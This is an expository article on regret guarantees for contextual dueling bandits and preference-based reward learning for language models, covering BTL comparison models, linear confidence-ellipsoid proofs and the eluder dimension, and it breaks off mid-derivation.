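# Regret guarantees for learning from comparisons when the reward model is a neural network

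## Choosing pairs of responses and counting the cost of poor choices

Dueling bandits are sequential decision problems in which a learner chooses two options at a time, learns which one someone prefers, and uses the answers to choose better pairs later. They are a variant of the multi-armed bandit, a standard machine learning model named after slot machines, in which the learner pulls one arm at a time and receives a numerical payout. In a dueling bandit the learner sees only the comparisons, but it still aims to collect as much reward as possible.

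People often compare more reliably than they rate. Learning from comparisons therefore suits search results, restaurants and films, and Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that it also suits the fine-tuning of large language models. Theorists study it by proving regret bounds, which are upper limits on the total reward an algorithm loses through poor choices while it is still learning. The best-understood bounds assume that reward is a linear function of known features. Developers of language models instead train neural networks to predict reward, and bounds for these networks need further assumptions.

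### One prompt, four answers, one bit

Suppose a user asks a language model how vaccines work, and the model drafts four candidate answers. One is clear and accurate, one is accurate but wordy, one is vague and one is wrong. Their true rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −1, but the learner has no access to these rewards. It picks two of the answers, shows them to a rater and receives a 1 if the rater prefers the first or a 0 if the rater prefers the second. Then the next prompt arrives, with four new candidates.

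The prompt is the *context* and each candidate answer is an *arm*. K is the number of arms available in a round (here 4), and T is the number of comparisons the learner makes. This setup is called a *contextual dueling bandit*. Arms can also be language models, as in *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025), where a router may send the user's query to any of them.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment at Google DeepMind similar to the vaccine example. For each prompt, their online algorithms sample sixteen responses, show two of them to a simulated rater and receive one choice. The 200,000 training prompts are all different and the learner sees each one only once, so it cannot learn by tallying wins for each answer. It has to apply what it learns from the vaccine question to questions it has not seen, which requires some assumption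 about the form of the reward function.

### From rewards to preference probabilities

It also takes an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model*. Write r(x, a) for the reward of arm a in context x. Then

P(rater prefers a to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets is the *reward gap*. The function that turns it into a probability, here the sigmoid σ, is the *link function*. The reward gap between the clear answer and the wordy one is 1, so the rater picks the clear answer with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. The gap between the clear answer and the wrong one is 3, so the rater picks the clear answer with probability σ(3), or about 0.95.

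Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, describe one process that generates such probabilities. The rater perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever answer seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), this process gives exactly the BTL formula. If they follow a standard normal distribution, it gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which has a different link function, and the same two gaps give probabilities of 0.76 and 0.98. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, state their results for either link function, as long as it is smooth and its slope stays above some positive number on the gaps that can occur.

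The formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to all four rewards leaves every preference probability unchanged, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the reward of a single answer, no matter how many are collected. This does not hurt the learner, because the losses it tries to avoid are also differences between rewards.

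### Two ways to count a loss

The best answer to the vaccine question has reward 2. *Two-arm regret* charges the learner for both answers it shows, each measured against the best one:

2·r(best) − r(first shown) − r(second shown),

summed over all T rounds. This is the definition in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. If the learner shows the wordy and the wrong answer, the round costs 2·2 − 1 − (−1) = 4. Many papers, Verma and colleagues' among them, halve the sum and call it average regret, which makes the same round cost 2. The stray factor is an old one. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) traces this kind of regret to a 2009 paper by Yue and Joachims, whose own version already differed by a factor of two from the one now common. It does no harm as long as nobody compares constants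 across papers.

*Weak regret* is the reward of the best answer minus the reward of the better of the two answers shown. For the wordy answer and the wrong answer, it is 2 − 1 = 1.

| Pair shown | Chance that the rater prefers the first | Two-arm regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear, clear | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| clear, wordy | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
| clear, wrong | 0.95 | 3 | 0 |
| wordy, vague | 0.73 | 3 | 1 |
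| wordy, wrong | 0.88 | 4 | 1 |

Pairing the clear answer with the wrong one gives the same two-arm regret as pairing the wordy one with the vague one, but its weak regret is zero. The right measure depends on what happens to the losing answer. Weak regret suits the case where a user reads both answers and keeps the better one, because that user has lost little. Two-arm regret is better where showing the worse option does damage in itself. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) gives clinical trials as an example, and a confidently wrong answer about vaccines is arguably a similar case.

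Weak regret never exceeds half the two-arm regret, so any upper bound on two-arm regret also bounds weak regret. For linear rewards, Bengs and colleagues showed that focusing on weak regret alone leaves little room for a much better guarantee. If each arm has d features and the feature vectors have length at most 1, then for every algorithm there is an instance on which weak regret grows at least like √(dT), the same order as the earlier lower bound for average regret.

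Showing the best answer against itself, as in the first row of the table, adds no regret, but the algorithm learns nothing from it because the gap is zero and the bit is a fair coin flip under every possible reward function. The problem is hard because the algorithm has to show two different answers to learn, and at least one of them usually adds regret. Ben Yahmed and colleagues account for this in their algorithm's selection rule, which scores each pair by the estimated rewards of the two arms plus a bonus for uncertainty about their gap. The bonus is zero when the arms are identical.

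### What a √T bound guarantees

Suppose all rewards lie between −2 and 2. Then the two-arm regret in each round is at most 8, so the total after T rounds is at most 8T, even if the learner shows the two worst answers every time. A bound that grows like T is therefore no evidence of learning. A smaller bound, such as 0.5T, would limit the average regret per round, but that limit would not shrink as the learner saw more comparisons.

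A bound that grows like √T is different, because dividing it by T gives something that shrinks. If total regret is at most √T, the average per round is at most

- 0.1 after 100 comparisons,
- 0.01 after 10,000,
- 0.001 after 1,000,000.

A hundred times as many comparisons reduce the average loss tenfold. Verma and colleagues take any such sublinear bound to mean that the learner will eventually find the best arm and show only that one. This slightly overstates the guarantee, because the average loss can approach zero even if the learner keeps choosing bad pairs forever, provided they become rare enough.

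The constant in front also matters. With a bound of 100√T, the three averages are 10, 1 and 0.1, and the first is uninformative because regret in a single round can't exceed 8 anyway. Real algorithms show a similar effect in a simulation from the 2017 paper *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret*, which has 50 arms and no contexts, and in which the better arm of any pair wins 80% of the time. An established algorithm called RUCB had roughly linear regret over the whole period plotted. According to the paper, many algorithms need around 10,000 comparisons on a problem of that size before their regret settles into the slow growth that the theory describes.

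For linear rewards, the constant is roughly the number of features, d, multiplied by a factor that comes from the link function. Ignoring that factor, the average regret is about d/√T, so the learner needs about d² comparisons to bring it below 1. That is a million comparisons if d is 1,000, and doubling the number of features quadruples the number of comparisons. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on d, but it is not obvious that d exists for the reward models that developers train.

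### Reward models and the trouble with fixed features

A language-model *reward model* starts as an ordinary language model, a transformer (a type of neural network) that has already learned to predict text. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually convert it by attaching a small linear head to its final hidden state, the vector of numbers that the last layer computes. The head reduces this vector to one number, the score of the response.

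They then fit the model to comparisons by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the raters' choices most probable under the BTL formula. This means minimizing a loss, which for one comparison is −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected one). Suppose the model scores the clear vaccine answer 1 point above the wordy one. If the rater agrees, the loss is 0.31. If the rater prefers the wordy answer, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient on the gap is nearly three times as large and points the other way. *From Approximation to Emergence* correctly describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, though textbook logistic regression has fixed inputs, while here the inputs to the last step come from a network that is also changing.

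The linear theory removes this complication by assumption. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) write the reward as θ·φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) is a known, fixed list of d features and θ is a list of d unknown weights. For a language model, they explain, φ is usually the pretrained network with its last layer removed. They acknowledge in a footnote that reward learning can train φ further in InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, and say that they hold φ fixed to keep the theory simple.

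Training the whole network remains common. *CRISP* (2026) builds reward models from two small Qwen3 models and trains both the transformer and the head. Asghari and colleagues update every part of a reward model based on Gemma, a Google language model with nine billion parameters. They also tried replacing the linear head with a small nonlinear network, but this brought no improvement outside their uncertainty-based exploration method. So the restrictive part of the assumption seems to be the frozen features rather than the linear last step.

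In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the two-billion-parameter gemma-2B-it, either by adding a nonlinear head to frozen features or by fine-tuning the whole model. They then measured how often each agreed with held-out preferences. With 40,000 training comparisons, the frozen model reached 63.9% and the fully fine-tuned model 68.8%. With 400,000, the figures were 63.8% and 72.1%. The gap is large for a test on which guessing gets 50%. Ten times the data did not improve the frozen model, so the problem appears to be that the set of functions it can learn does not contain a good enough answer, rather than that it had too little data.

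This is limited evidence, because it comes from a small 2024 model, and larger models may well have richer features. The frozen model also trailed by less than two points (69.5% against 71.2%) on MT-Bench, a test whose prompts differ from the training data. Still, *Less is Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern with low-rank fine-tuning, which saves compute by adjusting the network through small add-on matrices. It consistently beat training the head alone on the subsets of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

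### What could take the place of d

Without fixed features, the theory starts from a *reward class*, the set of reward functions that the learner considers. One example is the set of all linear functions of d given features. Another is the set of all functions that a particular transformer can compute by varying its parameters. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true reward function belongs to the class.

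The experiment by Asghari and colleagues shows how this can fail even in a simulation. Their simulated rater follows the BTL model exactly, so the link function is correct. But its rewards come from a network based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the Gemma model they were training, so the smaller network may not be able to reproduce them under any setting. They chose this setup because real human choices may also be more complex than language models.

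The *covering number* measures the size of a function class, even when the class is infinite. It is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a given accuracy of one of them. For a finite class, it is at most the number of functions in the class. The bounds depend on the logarithm of the covering number, which for a linear class with d weights is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. For example, rounding each weight to one of 100 values gives 100^d combinations, and the logarithm of this number is about 4.6·d.

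Ben Yahmed and colleagues use the covering number to decide which reward functions are still plausible after t comparisons. They keep every function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and the slack they allow grows with the logarithm of the covering number. This logarithm is at most about 6.9 for a class of a thousand functions and about 13.8 for a class of a million. The slack multiplies the logarithm by a sizeable constant, but the constant does not depend on the number of functions, so the slack can remain manageable even for very large classes.

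This covers only half of the role of d in the linear case. If the covering number is small, a modest number of comparisons is enough to predict further comparisons of the same kind. But a dueling bandit algorithm picks its own pairs, and two reward functions that agree on every pair so far may disagree sharply on the next. With d fixed features, this can happen only a limited number of times, but for general classes there may be no limit. Ben Yahmed and colleagues credit Russo and Van Roy with showing in 2013 that covering numbers are not enough to analyze bandits.

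Counting parameters does not give a useful bound either. If d is the number of parameters in the Gemma model, nine billion, then by the d² rule of thumb the average regret drops below 1 only after about 8 × 10^19 comparisons. Asghari and colleagues had 200,000 prompts. A meaningful regret bound for such a nonlinear model has to replace d with a quantity that is far smaller than the number of parameters and that limits how often the learner can be badly wrong about a pair it has not yet shown.

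## How the linear proof works and where it needs linearity

For linear rewards, the proof counts directions in feature space to bound how often the learner can be badly wrong. The reward gap between arms a and b is θ*·z, where θ* is the vector of true weights on the d features and z is the difference between the arms' feature vectors. Each comparison gives noisy information about θ* along the direction z. After comparisons in d linearly independent directions, any new z is a linear combination of earlier ones, so the learner already has some information about its reward gap.

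*Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) turned this idea into regret bounds. Later papers usually cite its two algorithms as Saha (2021). The proof constructs a region that very probably contains θ*. It then bounds each round's regret by the region's width in the direction of the pair shown, and shows that these widths cannot stay large.

### An ellipsoid around the estimated weights

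The learner estimates θ* by maximum likelihood. Let z_1, z_2 and so on be the difference vectors of the pairs shown so far, and let o_s be the rater's answer to pair s, 1 or 0. The estimate θ̂ solves

Σ (o_s − σ(θ̂·z_s)) z_s = 0.

Each outcome o_s equals its probability σ(θ*·z_s) plus a noise term ε_s with mean zero. Substituting this gives

Σ (σ(θ̂·z_s) − σ(θ*·z_s)) z_s = Σ ε_s z_s.

The left side compares the estimate with the truth, but only through the sigmoid. To remove the sigmoid, the proof uses the *inverse slope* κ, the largest value of 1 divided by the sigmoid's slope over the allowed gaps. If two weight vectors give gaps that differ by 0.1, their probabilities differ by at least 0.1/κ. κ is about 9.5 for gaps up to 2 and about 57 for gaps up to 4.

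Now collect the pairs in a d × d matrix V = Σ z_s z_sᵀ, and write ‖v‖_V for √(vᵀVv), a length that counts a direction more heavily the more the learner has explored it. Then

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ≤ κ · ‖Σ ε_s z_s‖_{V⁻¹}.

If the learner had fixed all its pairs in advance, the expected square of the noise term on the right would be at most d/4, because each outcome has variance at most 1/4 and the noise can enter in d directions. In fact the learner picks its pairs in response to earlier answers, which adds a logarithmic factor. In Saha and Gopalan's version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every round t after a warm-up satisfies

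‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ≤ β, with β = (κ/2)·√((d/2)·log(1 + 2t/d) + log(1/δ)).

The weight vectors within this distance of θ̂ form an ellipsoid, which serves as the learner's *confidence set*, the set of reward functions that still fit the comparisons well. It is short in directions that the learner has compared often and long in the others. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the estimated gap of any pair is off by at most

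β·w(z), where w(z) = √(zᵀV⁻¹z).

The number w(z) is the *width* of the pair.

V has an inverse only if the pairs shown so far cover all d directions. Saha and Gopalan ensure this with a warm-up of random pairs. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a regularization term to the likelihood, which puts a multiple of the identity matrix into V before the first comparison. The paper also repairs a gap in an earlier analysis, which assumed that the equation for θ̂ has a solution. It proves that the equation has exactly one solution with the regularization term, using a theorem from topology, Brouwer's invariance of domain.

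### Three comparisons by hand

Suppose the answers to the vaccine question have two features, accuracy and brevity, and V starts as the identity matrix. In each of the first two comparisons, the answers differ by 1 in accuracy and are equally brief, so z = (1, 0). In the third, the answers differ by 0.6 in accuracy and 0.8 in brevity.

| Latest comparison | Rows of V | Determinant of V | Width of (1, 0) | Width of (0, 1) |
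|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0), (0, 1) | 2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 0), (0, 1) | 3 | 0.58 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (3.36, 0.48), (0.48, 1.64) | 5.28 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

After two comparisons, V⁻¹ has 1/3 and 1 on its diagonal. A pair that differs only in accuracy has width √(1/3), or 0.58, while a pair that differs only in brevity still has width 1. The third comparison mixes the two features, so it reduces both widths, but mostly the width for brevity. If there were instead 99 comparisons of accuracy alone, the width for accuracy would be 0.1 and the width for brevity would still be 1.

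The ellipsoid's shape depends only on which pairs the learner has shown the rater. The rater's answers move its center but do not appear in the table.

### From width to regret

Regret depends on the best arm, which the learner does not know, so the selection rule must guarantee that the pair shown is at least as uncertain as the pairs that matter for regret. To do this, Saha and Gopalan's first algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP), drops every arm that some rival beats by more than β times the width of the pair. It then shows the two remaining arms whose pair has the greatest width.

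Suppose θ* lies in the ellipsoid. Then the best arm is never dropped. Let a be either of the arms shown.

- Arm a has survived, so the best arm's estimated lead over a is at most β times the width of that pair.
- The true lead can exceed the estimate by the same amount again, so it is at most 2β times the width.
- Both arms have survived, so the width of their pair is at most w_t, the width of the pair shown in round t.

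Each arm shown therefore has regret at most 2β·w_t, so the two-arm regret of the round is at most 4β·w_t. This regret can be large only if the pair shown is wide, and showing a wide pair gives the learner a lot of information.

### Why wide pairs run out

The *elliptical potential lemma* makes this precise by tracking the determinant of V. Each comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + w_t², where w_t is the width just before the comparison. In the example, the squared widths are 1, 0.5 and 0.76, so the determinant grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.76 = 5.28.

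The determinant can't grow very fast. If V starts as the identity matrix and every difference vector has length at most 1, the diagonal entries of V sum to at most d + T after T comparisons. The determinant is largest when the learner spreads its comparisons evenly over all directions, and even then it is at most (1 + T/d)^d. A squared width of at most 1 is never more than 2·log(1 + w_t²), so

Σ w_t² ≤ 2·log det V ≤ 2d·log(1 + T/d).

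With 10 features and 10,000 comparisons, the squared widths sum to at most 138. So at most 552 of the 10,000 pairs can have a width above 0.5, regardless of the prompts or how the learner chooses pairs. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit on the sum only to 152.

Cauchy-Schwarz turns the sum of squares into a sum of widths, and the total two-arm regret is at most

4β·Σ w_t ≤ 4β·√(T·Σ w_t²) ≤ 4β·√(2dT·log(1 + T/d)).

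The radius β contributes κ√d and the sum of widths contributes √(dT). Multiplying them gives κ·d·√T, up to logarithmic factors.

The constants in the bound are large. With 10 features, κ = 9.5 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring the warm-up, Saha and Gopalan's theorem allows an average two-arm regret of about 14 per round after 10,000 comparisons, although regret cannot exceed 4 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. After a million comparisons, it allows about 2.3. Simulated learners have much lower regret than the theorem allows. Saha and Gopalan ran several of their tests for only 1,500 rounds, and on linear rewards both of their algorithms had less regret than the older methods they tested.

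### Other ways to choose the pair

CoLSTIM, the algorithm of Bengs and colleagues, imitates the rater by adding to each arm's estimated reward a random error scaled by the uncertainty about that arm. The arm with the highest total becomes the first of the pair. Under the BTL model, the errors come from a Gumbel distribution cut off at a threshold. The second arm is the first one's toughest competitor, meaning the arm with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about how the two compare. Verma and colleagues use a similar rule with a neural network, but without the random errors on the first arm.

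Di and colleagues choose both arms at once by maximizing a score, which is the sum of the two estimated rewards and a bonus, here β times the width of the pair. Ben Yahmed and colleagues later used a score of the same form for general reward classes. The linear proof compares the chosen pair with the two pairs formed by replacing one of its arms with the best arm. The chosen pair scores at least as high as either, and adding the two inequalities removes every width that involves the best arm.

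Di and colleagues also write the three rules in one notation, leaving out CoLSTIM's random errors. The two-arm regret of a round is at most 4β·w_t for MaxInP, 3β·w_t for the rule that pairs the best arm with its toughest competitor, and 2β·w_t for their own rule. These are upper bounds, so the rule with the smallest constant need not do best. In their simulation, with 5 features, 32 arms and 4,000 rounds, the other two rules did only slightly better than MaxInP. Di and colleagues suggest that MaxInP falls behind because it picks among the surviving arms by uncertainty alone.

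The full algorithm, VACDB, also accounts for how noisy each comparison is. The variance of an outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater prefers the first arm. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.045 for a comparison between the clear vaccine answer and the wrong one. VACDB groups comparisons into layers by precision, estimates their variances and uses these estimates to narrow its confidence sets. Its regret bound replaces √T with the square root of the summed variances and adds terms that grow with T only through logarithms.

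Under the BTL model, an increase in κ can outweigh this gain. The variance of a comparison equals the slope of the sigmoid at its reward gap, so the decisive pairs with low variance also make κ large. If every comparison had variance 0.045, κ would be at least 22, and κ times the square root of the variance would be at least 4.7. For coin flips, this product can be as low as 2. The bound can therefore get worse as the rater becomes more decisive, even though VACDB's simulated regret fell when Di and colleagues scaled up θ* to make comparisons more decisive. Their limiting case, in which comparisons are deterministic and regret is about d, needs a link function that jumps from 0 to 1, which violates their assumption that the slope is positive and bounded.

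### Why the published rates differ in d

Saha and Gopalan's second algorithm, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel or Sta'D, has a smaller bound than MaxInP when each round offers few arms.

| Algorithm | Pair it shows once its estimates are precise | Published upper bound, without most logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | The widest pair among the surviving arms | κ·d·√T |
| Sta'D | The best surviving arm and its toughest competitor | κ·√(dT·log K) |
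| CoLSTIM | A randomly perturbed best arm and its toughest competitor | √(dT) |
| VACDB | The surviving pair with the highest rewards plus width | κ·d·√(sum of variances) |

In newer analyses by Ben Yahmed and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, κ appears only in terms that grow more slowly than √T, but the differences in how the bounds depend on d have other causes.

Sta'D has a smaller regret bound than MaxInP because its radius β is smaller. In MaxInP, β has to cover errors in every direction at once. Sta'D sorts its comparisons into stages so that the choice of pairs within a stage does not depend on that stage's outcomes. It then needs reliable estimates only for the pairs among K arms, so its radius contains √(log K) instead of √d. With 1,000 features and sixteen responses per prompt, Sta'D's √(dT·log K) is about 19 times smaller than MaxInP's d√T. If the number of arms is exponential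 in d, log K is about d and the advantage disappears.

The smaller rate also requires a long warm-up. By Saha and Gopalan's formula, Sta'D must start with more than 100 million random comparisons when there are 10 features, κ = 9.5 and δ = 0.05. The simulations also had 10 features but ran for only 1,500 rounds, so they used far fewer random comparisons than the formula requires.

Bengs and colleagues state a rate of √(dT)·log T for CoLSTIM, but Di and colleagues and Ben Yahmed and colleagues both list it at d√T. An assumption that Verma and colleagues quote from the CoLSTIM paper may explain the difference. Let λ_t be the smallest eigenvalue of V in round t, which measures how well the learner has explored its least explored direction. The paper assumes that the values of 1/√λ_t sum to at most c√T for some constant c. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the width of a pair is at most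 2/√λ_t, so the widths sum to at most 2c√T, without the √d factor from the potential lemma. But because t comparisons are spread over d directions, λ_t is at most about 4t/d, so c must be at least about √d, which brings the rate back to d√T.

The assumption is also hard to satisfy for a learner with low regret. To explore the direction of θ*, the learner has to show pairs with a reward gap, and each such pair adds at least its gap to the two-arm regret. If the regret grows only like √T, then for a fixed θ* the eigenvalue λ_t grows no faster than √t. The sum of 1/√λ_t then grows at least like T^(3/4), which is faster than √T.

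Lower bounds depend on the setting in the same way. Saha and Gopalan derive their lower bound from ordinary linear bandits, in which each arm gives a numerical reward. If the rewards have Gumbel noise, a learner can pull two arms in turn and tell a dueling algorithm which gave the larger reward, and this counts as a BTL comparison. A dueling algorithm with very low regret would therefore also solve the numerical problem in twice as many rounds, so the known lower bound of √(dT) for that problem carries over. Bengs and colleagues prove a stronger bound of d√T for problems in which each feature can be as large as 1, so that a feature vector can have length √d. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute a d√T lower bound to a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, and conclude that their own linear rate of d√T is optimal. Neither result contradicts Sta'D's smaller rate, since Di and colleagues describe the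 d√T lower bound as one for exponentially many arms.

### Where the proof uses linearity

The proof needs linearity so that a parameter vector of finite dimension d can describe the reward and a single matrix can summarize all the uncertainty about it. Linearity also supports the proof's potential argument, which shows that little uncertainty remains once the learner has explored about d directions.

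A linear reward has d unknown parameters, so noise can push the estimate in only d directions, which is why β grows like √d. A neural network also has finitely many weights, but there may be billions of them. Distance between weight vectors is also a poor measure of a network's error, because very different weights can compute the same reward function.

A single matrix V is enough because a pair's reward gaps under two weight vectors θ and θ′ differ by exactly (θ − θ′)·z. This formula holds for every pair and everywhere in the ellipsoid, so V gives the width even for pairs that the learner has never shown. In a neural network, how a small weight change affects a reward gap depends on the current weights, so a matrix computed at one setting of the weights can give the wrong widths at another, unless the weights barely move during training.

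The potential is limited because a pair can be wide only if it points in a direction that the learner has hardly explored, and there are only d independent directions. A nonlinear reward function can agree with the learner's estimate on every topic except one brand of vaccine. Comparisons on other topics then don't reveal the error, and a rich enough class contains functions with a similar exception for every other topic. The *eluder dimension* measures how long a sequence of comparisons can be if each one can reveal an error that the earlier ones did not. For linear rewards, it is d up to a logarithmic factor.

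## Eluder dimension as a replacement for the number of features

In *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, Russo and Van Roy (2013) explain the name with the example of a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters but each time has to tell them something that does not follow from her earlier statements. The eluder dimension measures how long she can continue before her position is clear. In a dueling bandit, the hidden position is the true reward function, and each comparison reveals a little about it.

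To replace d with the eluder dimension in the regret proof, we need a way to choose pairs without an ellipsoid and count large prediction errors without a determinant.

### The definition

The eluder dimension is defined for a class of functions that assign a number to each query. In Russo and Van Roy's setting, a query is a single arm and the number is its expected reward. In a dueling bandit, a query is a context and a pair of arms, and the number is the difference between the two arms' rewards.

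Fix an accuracy ε > 0. A query q is *ε-dependent* on earlier queries q_1, …, q_n if any two functions f and f′ in the class that satisfy

√(Σ (f(q_i) − f′(q_i))²) ≤ ε

also satisfy f(q) − f′(q) ≤ ε. Otherwise, q is *ε-independent* of them. The *ε-eluder dimension* is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each query is ε′-independent of the ones before it.

If a query is dependent, any two functions that nearly agree on the earlier queries must also nearly agree on this one, so it poses little risk to the learner. If it is independent, some pair of functions nearly agrees on the earlier queries but differs by more than ε on the new one. Small disagreements on the earlier queries add up. Two functions that differ by 0.01 on each of 100 queries have a total discrepancy of 0.1, the same as if they differed by 0.1 on one query.

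The clause about ε′ ensures that the dimension never increases as ε increases, which the regret proof requires. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) defines the dimension with the true function as one of the two functions compared, which can only make the dimension smaller.

### Three classes worked by hand

First, suppose there are N arms with unrelated rewards between 0 and 1. If ε is below 1, each new arm is independent of the arms already queried, because two reward functions can agree on all of those and differ by 1 on the new one. A repeated arm is dependent on the earlier queries. The eluder dimension is therefore N, and the learner has to try every arm.

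N arms form N(N − 1)/2 pairs to query, but the dimension of the reward gaps is only about N, up to a logarithmic factor. The gap between the clear and the vague vaccine answer is the gap between clear and wordy plus the gap between wordy and vague, so the N − 1 gaps along a chain connecting all the arms determine the rest.

In the second class, one unknown arm has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. The class contains only N functions, one for each possible position of the good arm. If the learner queries the arms in order, then for any arm k before the last, the function that puts the reward on arm k and one that puts it on a later arm both predict 0 on every earlier arm. They differ by 1 on arm k, so arm k is independent of its predecessors. Only the last arm is dependent, because the values on the other arms determine its value. The dimension is therefore N − 1, which Russo and Van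 Roy round to N.

This class shows why a covering number is not enough. With 1,000 arms, the logarithm of the number of functions is only 6.9, but the eluder dimension is 999. Predicting the rewards of randomly chosen arms is trivial, because always predicting 0 is wrong for only one arm in a thousand. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of the difficulty of such prediction, is 1. But finding the good arm takes about 500 pulls on average. Comparisons can at best halve the search, by testing two arms at once.

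The third class is linear functions, whose dimension would be d if ε-independence meant exact linear independence. It is somewhat larger because a query in an old direction can still be informative if it is much stronger than the earlier ones. Suppose vaccine answers differ only in accuracy, by at most 1, the weight on accuracy lies between −1 and 1, and ε is 0.1. A pair that differs by just over 0.05 can start the sequence, because two possible weights can differ by 2, which makes their gaps differ by just over 0.1. After that, a pair is independent only if its squared difference in accuracy exceeds the sum of all earlier squared differences. This sum at least doubles with each pair, so the sequence has at most ten pairs. With ε = 0.01, it has at most seventeen.

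For d features, the same doubling can occur in each direction, so the dimension is about d·log(1/ε). If the weight vector has length at most S and the feature vectors have length at most γ, the explicit bound is

3d · (e/(e − 1)) · ln(3 + 12S²γ²/ε²) + 1.

*A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) states the bound with both lengths, S and γ. Russo and Van Roy leave γ out of their statement but include it in their proof. The proof is another version of the determinant argument, in which each independent query multiplies the determinant of V by at least 1.5. For one feature and ε = 0.1, with S = γ = 1, the bound is about 35, whereas the true eluder dimension is 10. For ten features, the bound is about 338.

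### Choosing a pair from any reward class

Suppose that in each round the learner has a fitted reward function r̂ and a confidence set that contains r̂ and, with high probability, the true reward function r*. A simple rule for choosing the pair is to show

- as a, the arm with the highest reward under r̂,
- as b, the arm that maximizes r(b) − r(a), where the maximum runs over all arms and all reward functions r in the confidence set.

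Arm b has the largest lead over a under any reward function that the data still allow. If b is a itself, none of these functions ranks any arm above a, so a is the best arm and the round adds no regret.

Let r̃ be the function that gave b its lead, and let e be the largest difference between r(b) − r(a) and r̂(b) − r̂(a) over all r in the set. The two arms then have the following regret.

- For arm a, the regret is the true lead of the best arm over a. This is at most r̃(b) − r̃(a), because the learner picked b and r̃ to make the lead as large as possible and r* was among the candidates. Since r̂ ranks b no higher than a, the lead under r̃ is at most e. The regret of a is therefore at most e.
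- For arm b, the regret is the best arm's true lead over a minus b's own true lead over a. The first of these is again at most r̃(b) − r̃(a), and the second is r*(b) − r*(a). Both r̃ and r* give gaps within e of the fitted gap, so they differ by at most 2e. The regret of b is therefore at most 2e.

The two-arm regret of the round is at most 3e. Nothing in this argument uses features or linearity.

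For the vaccine question, suppose the confidence set contains only these three functions.

| Reward function | Clear | Wordy | Vague | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| True | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A third that still fits | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |

The fitted function ranks the wordy answer first, so that is arm a. The clear answer leads the wordy one by 1 under the true function, but the vague answer leads it by 1.5 under the third function, so the vague answer is arm b. The fitted gap between vague and wordy is −1, so the largest error is 2.5 and the bound on regret is 7.5. The actual regret is (2 − 1) + (2 − 0) = 3. The round has high regret, but it tests the third function directly. If the rater keeps preferring the wordy answer in comparisons like this one, the third function will drop out of the set.

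The factor of three is the same as for linear rewards, and the joint score that Ben Yahmed and colleagues use would again reduce it to two.

### Why large errors run out

The confidence set must be small enough to be useful and large enough to contain the true function. Russo and Van Roy center it on a least-squares fit. They show that, with high probability, a wrong function can fit the data better than the true one only if the two nearly agree on the queries made so far. The squared distance between the fit and the true function, summed over those queries, is therefore at most 8η²·log(M/δ), where M is the covering number, δ is the allowed chance of failure and η is the scale of the noise. For infinite classes, the bound includes a small extra term for rounding.

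Their rewards are numbers, but the result carries over if the learner fits preference probabilities to the rater's answers. An answer of 0 or 1 has η = 1/2, so the limit becomes 2·log(M/δ). This limits the error in probabilities. Errors in the reward gaps are at most κ times as large, so their squares sum to at most

β = 2κ²·log(M/δ).

Let D be the ε-eluder dimension of the reward gaps. How many pairs can the learner show whose largest error exceeds ε?

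For any such pair, some function r in the confidence set differs from r̂ by more than ε on the pair's gap. If the pair is ε-dependent on a group of earlier pairs, the squared differences between r and r̂ on that group must sum to more than ε². If it is ε-dependent on K separate groups, the sum over all of them is more than Kε². But this sum cannot exceed β because r is in the confidence set, so K must be less than β/ε².

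Now suppose the learner sorts its surprising pairs into boxes. It puts each new pair into a box whose contents the pair is ε-independent of. By the definition of D, no box can hold more than D pairs in this way. Once all the boxes are full, the next pair must be ε-dependent on every one of them. With β/ε² boxes or more, this contradicts the previous paragraph, so the number of surprising pairs is at most about

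(β/ε² + 1)·D.

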